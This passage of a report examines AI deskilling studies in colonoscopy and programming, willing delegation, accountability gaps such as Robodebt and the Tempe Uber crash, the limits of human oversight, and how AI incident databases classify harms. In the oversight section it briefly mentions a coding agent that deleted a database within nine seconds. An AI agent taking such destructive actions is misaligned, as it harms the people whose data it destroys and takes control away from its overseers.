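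The Hospitalist reports that in the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. The doctors may have lost skill and the software only partly made up for it, or something else may have lowered detection in every examination, with or without AI. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

Budzyń and two co-authors later wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. Their reply appeared beside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The three also pointed out that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit, because the unassisted examinations come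 from doctors whom AI has already affected.

### A trial that took the software away

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the trial measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

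| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than before and three found them more often.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once people work unaided again. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills because they never relied much on the software. It didn't improve their detection rate, and some of them found its alarm sound disturbing.

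The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and all seven were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a decline. The claim that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is currently based on one study with serious confounders, and the best later test neither confirms it nor rules it out.

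### Skills people never acquire

The Polish doctors may have lost a skill, but most of the newer experiments study people who are still learning. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones and argues that studies of AI use at work mostly observe the former. "Erosion" describes only the loss of skills people already had. If trainees never learn to read payslips, no skill has eroded, but ten years later the benefits office may still have nobody who can check the system.

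In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everybody then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where both authors did the work, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

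The result for finding errors is the most worrying, because programmers need that skill to supervise an AI that writes code. But some people in the AI group did well. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six ways of using the assistant. People who asked it for explanations or concepts, or who made sure they understood its code, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. Those who handed over the work or left the debugging to it averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. Only a few people used each approach, and they chose it themselves, so the more curious programmers may have learned more with or without AI.

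*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with similar results. The researchers gave people fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had the answers, and then removed the assistant without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems and the control group 74 per cent. This gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people with a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent.

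About three-fifths of the AI group in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. These two groups had similar scores at the start, but they may have differed in other ways.

People who copied answers may have missed the practice that the control group got, or lost the will to try. They skipped more of the final problems than the control group, and nobody's pay depended on getting answers right. Either explanation is more plausible than forgetting how fractions work during a session of about 15 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that direct answers displace practice, but weaker evidence about how years of use would affect a skilled worker.

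AI can also improve people's work while leading them to retain less of it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students on a coding task. Those with AI scored 89 per cent and the others 69 per cent, but immediately afterwards only 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 per cent of the others. Somebody who can't remember their code will probably find it harder to repair, though remembering a line isn't the same as knowing how to program. Fan describes a similar result in an essay-writing experiment with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

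AI assistance can also improve people's skills. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes that Fan reviews, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged and guided their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. The learners in Kumar's trial did the work themselves and had the AI comment on it, rather than asking it for answers.

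The long-term evidence is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that suggested AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two major programming contests. Strong programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, or they might have improved anyway. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population, because the studies that measure skill are small and the large datasets of AI use don't measure it.

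### Willing delegation

Suppose the benefits officer knows how often the system errs, enjoys having more time for difficult claimants, and would choose the same arrangement again. This officer may not have lost any autonomy.

One view is that the arrangement is not a loss, because the officer endorses it. Choosing what to focus on is part of running one's own life, and everybody delegates tasks to accountants, mechanics and colleagues. People who know what they are giving up, can take it back and approve of the arrangement are using their judgement when they delegate. An outsider who calls this a loss is replacing their preferences with his own.

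Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't treat deference as disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By this standard, somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has not lost any power.

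Delegation may gradually remove the condition that people can take the task back. If the officer agrees to delegate and two years later can't assess a claim from payslips, the agreement has become hard to reverse. This doesn't defeat the argument, because people do freely choose things they can't undo, such as having a child. But the officer has to agree to the probable loss of the skill as well as the handover of the task.

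A stronger objection is that the system may have shaped the preference used to justify it. Most of the users Sharma and colleagues found acting on distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. Such conversations also received a thumbs up more often than average in the feedback data. These users' contentment therefore does not show that they lost nothing.

A defender of endorsement can reply that these users were misinformed, so their approval never met the conditions. That seems right, but it doesn't cover someone who has all the facts and has come to prefer the assistant's decisions after months of taking its advice. Still, every preference has causes. Parents and teachers shape what people want, and few would say that this makes all their later choices inauthentic. The objector therefore needs a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

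Regret is an unreliable test of lost autonomy. Many of the users who disowned their AI-written messages had just been rejected or blocked. They might have been delighted with the same messages had they worked, although the messages would have been no more their own. A better test is whether somebody would still approve after learning how the preference arose and spending some time without the system. This test only works if the person can still judge the arrangement. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish narrow deskilling, such as slower mental arithmetic because of calculators, from a broad decline in reasoning, writing and judgement. A person with a calculator can still decide whether using it is a good idea. If a person's judgement has declined, their approval is less reliable, although no study has yet shown a loss that broad.

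The other reply to endorsement is that some skills protect other people. An endoscopist may be happy to let the software look for polyps, but the patient is the one harmed if it fails and the doctor no longer notices. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who stop practising one part of a task can use their attention better elsewhere, for instance by examining the bowel more completely. They think this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs for times when the software is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the software off.

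That practice has a drawback too. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. At those rates, 1,000 practice examinations on real patients would leave about 80 more people with no adenoma found, which is a good reason to do as much of the practice as possible in simulation. The benefit of AI isn't certain, since Zhou's own hospital found no benefit and stopped using the software.

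The argument about protecting others is persuasive, but it rests on duty and safety rather than the doctor's autonomy. An employer can require an endoscopist to keep practising for the patients' sake without claiming that the doctor's choice to delegate was inauthentic. Likewise, in the benefits office, the officer's consent may mean that the officer has lost nothing, but the cleaner never agreed to let a system decide her claim, and she still needs somebody who can read her payslips.

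## When no one can be held to account

Even if the benefits office employs someone who can read payslips, the cleaner still has to get that person to read hers. She needs accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the office, and the forum could be an appeals tribunal or a court. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) take this definition to leave four questions to settle in each setting: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

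An accountability gap exists when nobody can properly make anyone explain, answer for or repair a harm. If the office sends the cleaner a full explanation but nobody can reverse the decision, she has transparency without accountability. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish a liable party, who compensates the victim, from an accountable one, who steps forward to answer for what happened. The vendor could pay the cleaner's arrears without ever saying why its system misread her back pay.

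### Three kinds of opacity

The cleaner might fail to get an answer because she can't see into one of three things:

- The model: nobody can say why the system recommended stopping her support.
- The division of labour: she can't find out who chose the system, who set the quota of sixty, or who left the payslips off the screen.
- The route to redress: she can't find out where to complain, what evidence she needs, or who has the power to restore her payments.

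Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar distinction between technical, organisational and legal "black boxes". In their account, the organisational kind arises when an agency automates work in which case officers used to exercise discretion in direct contact with citizens. Much of that discretion passes to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who choose the data. Citizens don't meet these people, who may work for a private contractor that doesn't want to disclose anything.

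Explaining the model's output removes only the first kind of opacity. Australia's Robodebt scheme was very opaque, but almost entirely in the other two ways.

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare. It took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other half. His yearly earnings are A$26,000, so the formula assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, and he appears to owe money for the thirteen fortnights in which he truthfully reported earning nothing.

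Staff had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't, the government could base a debt on the average. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

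Anyone who can divide by 26 can understand this formula, but understanding it didn't help the people who received debt letters. The July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", shows why. One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the law behind it. Lawyers in the second department had advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for debts without new legislation, but the people who received the letters did not know about this advice.

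The route to redress was also obscure. From 2017 some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging, including Terry Carney, the academic whose article the Deloitte report later cited under the wrong title. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level and the government didn't appeal against them, so the government could cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method for everyone else. It didn't stop until November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court.

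Some accountability followed. The Royal Commission referred individuals for possible civil action or prosecution, and in 2024, nine years after the scheme began, the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Robodebt used no machine learning, so a theory of accountability gaps has to cover ordinary software too. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum provided one in 1996, when she described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. She later revised the list for machine learning with Cooper and others.

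| Barrier | The problem in 1996 | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several firms and teams build a system, so it is hard to tell whose fault caused a harm | Developers reuse other people's datasets and trained models, often for purposes the makers never specified |
| "Bugs" | Developers present errors as inevitable | Statistical models do make some errors inevitably, so the excuse is more believable |
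| The computer as scapegoat | People blame a machine, which can't bear moral blame | Developers can point to a guaranteed error rate, or to chance in the training process |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim rights over software and disclaim the damage it does | Companies cite trade secrets to refuse audits, and blame users for misuse |

The second and third barriers can work together. Suppose engineers show that a system for detecting tumours is 94 per cent accurate, and it then misses a patient's tumour. They can say the model is performing as promised. If the patient objects that overall accuracy doesn't excuse this mistake, they can call the mistake a bug. If she asks why nobody fixed the bug, they can cite the 94 per cent figure again. Cooper and colleagues answer that an error margin results from human decisions. Somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough to use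 on patients, and that person can explain why.

Cooper and colleagues don't think the barriers are permanent. Many computer scientists accepted a duty to correct unfair results when they could have dismissed them as an unavoidable effect of biased data. For harms that many people contribute to, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault. The cost then falls on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm instead of on the victim. This is a sensible way to get the cleaner her money, but she still wouldn't have an answer to her question about the decision.

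### Matthias's gap and three others

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly hide people who are at fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines, nobody may be at fault. Manufacturers are normally held responsible for defects because they can foresee and control what their products do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways its maker could not have predicted. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility won't cover some of the harm they do.

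Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this is one gap among four. The last column applies their list to the benefits office.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anybody who deserves blame, since nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm | An update changes how the system reads payslips in a way that careful testing would not have revealed |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The officer can't tell the cleaner why he stopped her support |
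| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its actions to a forum that can judge them | The office tells a tribunal that its contract forbids it to disclose how the system works |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The vendor's engineers think that evictions are the office's concern |

Active responsibility, unlike the other kinds, concerns the future, so a gap in it can exist before anything has gone wrong. Moral accountability applies between ordinary people as well as officials. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because she doesn't know how the software reached it.

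The list makes it easier to see what a proposed remedy would leave undone. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a proposal that a person of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous machine does. Some makers of self-driving cars have made similar pledges. With a pledge, victims know whom to pursue, but the person who made it may know nothing about why a particular car crashed.

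### Somebody always chose to deploy it

A sceptic can object that responsibility gaps rarely occur, because people choose to install AI systems. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage", arguing that current systems can't bear any responsibility, so none can pass from people to machines. Designers are responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting and the pressures they create, and operators for the checks they are supposed to make.

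Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a more moderate case, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. They accept that AI may cause some harms for which nobody is to blame, but they don't think this is new. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts these collapses if the builders kept the risk as low as was technically feasible and protected each person exposed to it.

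Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still argue about what it means for AI. Without an agreed standard, nobody can tell a blameless accident from negligence. This is a good reply to Simpson and Müller, but it doesn't show that blameless accidents are common. *Agency and Architectural Limits* seems right that most harms involve a human choice somebody could criticise, and Robodebt involved many such choices.

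*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents strengthen Matthias's case, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But responsibility rarely requires complete control. For example, dog owners and employers are held responsible for much of what their dogs and employees do, even though they can't fully predict it.

The objection is much weaker against gaps in public accountability. If somebody chose to deploy a system, there is a person to question, but that doesn't give the cleaner the power to question them. In Robodebt there were responsible officials throughout, but for years nobody made them answer for the scheme. These gaps don't depend on how unpredictable the technology is, so they may well be the more common kind.

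### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the person held responsible for a harm is the wrong one, or only one of several who were responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

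One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed to know, and the indirect one gave them wrong information. Early headlines blamed human error.

Certification rules can produce the same result even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. In aviation, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so only the pilot is left to blame.

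Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer, and that the technicians couldn't have seen the fault. Crumple zones are more likely when an accident becomes public immediately and it appears that the operator could have intervened.

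### The Tempe crash

Both conditions held on 18 March 2018, when the Uber test car in Hoffmann and Frase's example killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bus & Motorcoach News reported in *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* that investigators found the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the operator.

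The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but can't prosecute anyone. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) attributes the collision to a wider range of causes than the prosecutors did.

| Party | Investigators' finding | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Probable cause: she failed to watch the road because of her phone | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' supervised probation |
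| Uber | Contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against complacency | None; a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in 2019 |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributed through insufficient oversight of testing | None |

The investigators also listed the pedestrian's own decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

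Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

This case is only partly a moral crumple zone. The operator could have prevented the death, and the investigators named her failure first, so blaming her was not a mistake. But the people who decided that one person should watch a nearly autonomous car for hours faced no criminal charge, even though human factors research had long shown that people do this job badly.

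No single forum had all the powers in Bovens's definition, either. The investigators questioned Uber and published their judgement but couldn't punish it. The criminal court could punish, but only the operator came before it. Uber settled with members of the woman's family within two weeks, paying compensation without having to defend its decisions in a trial.

### Oversight as an alibi

Uber employed its operator as a human safeguard. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments do the same when they require a person to oversee an algorithm. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require human discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that the research supports none of these as a reliable protection, for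 much the same reasons that people misjudge when to follow AI advice.

His second criticism, which would matter even if the overseers were good at their job, is that a human check makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt and provides somebody to blame later. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that influenced what help jobseekers received. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a second opinion for its staff.

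In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers investigated badly, but they hadn't chosen to buy a tool with that record.

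Courts can do something similar. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, its use needs a better defence than a judge's discretion.

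Robodebt is consistent with Green's argument, even though the harm grew after the government removed human checks. The earlier staff could collect payslips and work out the answer themselves, which is closer to doing the job than overseeing a machine. Green also opposes letting algorithms run alone. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. A rule like this could have stopped Robodebt early if it had forced the government to publish its lawyers' advice. But it would also slow down useful systems, and its value would depend on whether reviewers could recognise a bad justification.

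Officers who record every error they catch, and can publish the total, give a tribunal evidence against the managers who bought the system. So if Green means that good oversight always protects the people in charge, he overstates his case.

### Who answers for agents

Mitchell and colleagues observe that companies leave the oversight of AI agents almost entirely to users, telling them to check the output but giving them hardly any means of doing so. They want developers to build in pauses at important points, and employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills.

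Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must understand when to act and have enough control to do it. Many current arrangements would not meet this condition. Poorly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The person who watched a coding agent delete a database in nine seconds was in this position.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. Somebody corrects individual outputs in real time, somebody else watches for patterns and redesigns the system or the work, and a third party enforces rules and contracts. In the benefits office, the officer belongs to the first layer. The quota and the missing payslips are problems for the second layer, so blaming the officer for them would confuse the two. Researchers from several fields proposed this framework, but they haven't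 yet shown that organisations that follow it cause less harm.

The wording of an explanation can also obscure the role of people in the upper layers. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that engineers call a system "autonomous" if it runs without step-by-step instructions, whereas moral philosophers use the word for a being that can govern itself by principles. When a company says that an agent acted autonomously, the second meaning makes the statement sound like a full explanation, even though somebody defined the agent's permissions and authorised its use. Amazon's explanation for its cloud outage, "user error", can also end an inquiry early if nobody asks who chose the default settings.

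Medsker and Virmani nevertheless believe that agents create a real accountability vacuum, because no single actor controls the whole causal chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing law fits them poorly. Speed is the reason most specific to agents, but it is also a reason to hold the deployer responsible, since the deployer knew how fast the agent would act before switching it on.

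### A harm, or a condition for other harms

Taxonomies differ in how they classify an accountability gap. Ahmed and colleagues treat it as a risk to collaboration, while Abercrombie and colleagues list loss of due process among the harms. Both can be right, because the gap is a risk until someone needs an answer and cannot get one, at which point it becomes a harm.

The accountability gap already harms a claimant if the office correctly refuses her claim but gives no reason, because she can't find out what to change before she applies again. If an office has no appeals process but no claimant has yet wanted to appeal, the gap is only a hazard. A register that treated the gap as a harm in itself would record the same harm for every claimant, including those who never needed an explanation. That view may still be true as political philosophy, since everybody arguably has an interest in officials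 who can be questioned.

The gap also lets other harms continue. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can avoid blame have less reason to prevent the next failure. Under Robodebt, the government could lose individual cases at the tribunal and keep running the scheme for more than two years.

A taxonomy therefore needs a harm category for people who sought an explanation or a remedy and couldn't get it, and a separate field for the accountability gap itself. That field could use Cooper and colleagues' four questions about who must answer, for what, to whom and when. Recording only whether anybody was punished would make the Tempe crash appear to have no gap, so a coder should compare what each party controlled with what it had to answer for. The entry also needs a date. The operator's case took more than five years to end, and a coder working from the first news reports would have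 had only the police chief's guess.

The field should also distinguish cases where nobody was at fault from cases where somebody was at fault but nobody could hold them to account. Strict liability or a compensation fund would help victims in the first kind of case. In the second, victims also need a tribunal or regulator that can demand documents and change the decision.

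## Classifying real incidents

A coder can classify a harm only if somebody has reported it. Three public records collect such reports, and cases reach them in different ways.

| Record | How cases get in | What an entry contains | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and specialists submit reports | A summary, links to the reports, and labels from several taxonomies | 1,505 incidents |
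| AIAAIC repository | Individuals and organisations submit press reports, court papers and research | A summary, links to the sources, and details such as the system's name | 2,249 entries |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Language models search international news | Types of harm, affected parties and an AI-written explanation | Over 17,000 incidents |

The first two figures are Wang and colleagues' counts from 17 June 2026, and the third comes from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The OECD monitor is much larger because software collects its cases, and, judging by its name, it also includes hazards. It still misses any case that no journalist covered.

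The AI Incident Database lists 988 of its incidents under MIT's categories. A program assigned the labels, naming AI as the cause of 699 incidents (71 per cent), humans as the cause of 281 (28 per cent), and "other" for 8. In the research literature, "other" accounts for 21 per cent of coded risks. A case with two causes, such as the cleaner's, would fit best under "other", but the program nearly always chose either AI or humans.

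The five largest subject domains contain 948 of these incidents. That leaves at most 40, or 4 per cent, for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm together, compared with 26 per cent of the risks in the 2025 version of MIT's repository. Part of the gap probably comes from giving each incident only one domain. The system misread the cleaner's back pay, so her case could easily go under "lack of capability or robustness", which has 253 incidents. Ibrahim and colleagues found over-reliance in the same database when they searched specifically for it.

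### The MIT tracker's severity scale

MIT's incident tracker rates the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database. It has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and one incident can score in several categories. The cleaner's case might rate above negligible for financial loss and human rights. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't distinguish a trivial harm from an unreported one. If the news report left out the cleaner's distress, her psychological harm would be rated negligible.

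The company Arcola AI built and runs the system, which uses a language model to read the reports and assign the ratings. According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as often as two independent experts agree with each other. The model could still make more mistakes than an individual expert. Suppose two experts each match the consensus on 90 per cent of yes-or-no ratings and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that matches the consensus on 82 per cent would fit MIT's description but make nearly twice as many mistakes as either expert. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them by further analysis.

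The scale does not cover diffuse harms such as the radiologist's gradual loss of skill, although the tracker could rate a tumour that she missed as a result.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers test a scheme's categories by having people label the same incidents independently. For example, two coders might each review the same 100 incidents and decide which ones involved an error that nobody noticed in time.

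| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 5 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 65 |

They agree on 85 incidents, but they would also agree on many if they labelled at random. The first coder answers "yes" 25 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. By chance, both would say "yes" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 per cent of cases and "no" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 per cent, for a total of 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieve:

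κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. Rowe and colleagues had two people judge whether 100 AI-written summaries correctly described the harm in the original post. The judges agreed on 92 per cent, but kappa was only 0.29. For example, they could have both accepted 90 summaries, both rejected 2, and disagreed on 8. Two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.91 for the same judgements. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the category is.

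### Agreement in real schemes

Wang and colleagues report high agreement between two coders who independently labelled 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the twelve failure modes and was 0.95 for whether the agent's autonomy was low or high.

| Failure mode | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Unclear agent role (highest) | 0.93 |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 0.81 |
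| Failure goes undetected | 0.80 |
| No effective repair | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift (lowest) | 0.74 |

The last four rows have the lowest scores. Three of them, covering unnoticed errors, dependence and the lack of a remedy, are close to the breakdowns this report examines in detail. The scores are still good, but some depend on very few cases. "No effective repair" applies to 6 per cent of the whole collection, so the sample probably contained only eight or nine examples. One or two more disagreements would have lowered its kappa noticeably.

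The volunteers who tested the AIAAIC taxonomy used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two coders. Their software calculated alpha for each incident and drew a diagram of who had chosen what. Abercrombie and colleagues use the average alpha to track progress and expect it to rise towards 1 as the definitions improve, but never reach it. But annotators who discuss their disagreements every week also learn to think alike, so a rising alpha could partly reflect their shared habits.

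Wang and colleagues' result has the same limitation, because the two coders were the lead authors, who had revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. Their agreement shows that people who know the scheme well can apply it consistently, but it doesn't show whether a regulator's new employee could do so from the written definitions.

High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are true or that a category is useful. If a newspaper blames "the algorithm" for the cleaner's loss and leaves out the quota, two careful coders will both enter "AI" and miss the quota's role. The program gave 958 of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database the timing "post-deployment", so coders would probably agree on that field nearly every time but learn very little from it.

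Low agreement between coders is more informative than high agreement because it shows that a count depends on who did the coding. The cause may be a poor definition or an incident report that leaves out necessary facts. A better definition won't help if, for example, the report doesn't include whether anyone checked the output.

### Coverage and ease of use

A scheme can also fail because it has no category for a harm. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out and found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, they missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, in addition to the 695 they used. All 23 fitted an existing failure mode, which is good evidence that the categories cover the incidents in these two repositories.

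La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories of workplace risk with ten earlier schemes. Nine of the ten had a full match for discriminatory outcomes and seven for physical risks. None had a full match for operational or strategic failures, and only two had one for erroneous actions by an agent. This suggests that earlier schemes covered little of what goes wrong inside an organisation. But a comparison that starts from one team's categories can find gaps only in the other schemes. Starting from Ahmed and colleagues' six clusters would have shown that La Malfa and colleagues have no category named for an accountability gap.

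They also tested the scheme on 26 workers in software, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each worker classified five scenarios under three taxonomies, which were shown in random order with their names hidden.

| | La Malfa and colleagues | Earlier taxonomy of generative AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Average ease of use, out of 7 | 5.75 | 5.46 |
| Easier of the two, out of 130 comparisons | 54 | 30 |

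The other 46 comparisons were ties. The difference in ease is small, and the significance test treated the 130 ratings as independent, although each worker gave five. Workers found a fitting category in 97.7 per cent of cases, compared with 96.2 and 96.9 per cent for the other two taxonomies, a difference of one or two classifications out of 130. A case counted as fitting if the worker chose any category, so these percentages don't measure whether two workers would choose the same one.

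Workers using the third taxonomy, MIT's seven domains, put 52 per cent of the scenarios into one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". People found the taxonomy easy to use partly because almost anything fitted under this broad heading. A family doctor in the trial said that MIT's scheme emphasised the technical failure, while the workplace scheme captured the danger to a patient given the wrong medicine.

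### A taxonomy from Reddit posts

Rowe and colleagues built a taxonomy from what users say about AI, without using an existing list. A language model searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, selected 575,000 that seemed to describe AI harms, and grouped their topics into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The model fees were about $3,500, so researchers could afford to repeat the analysis often. The selection was broad, as only 70 per cent of 50 selected posts that were checked described an AI harm, and the largest category is "user frustration and dissatisfaction".

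Two researchers then compared the Reddit taxonomy with MIT's 24 subdomains. It fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3: power centralisation, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. People seldom post about these because they can't easily connect them to a particular product. More than 70 per cent of the posts concerned harm to the person posting.

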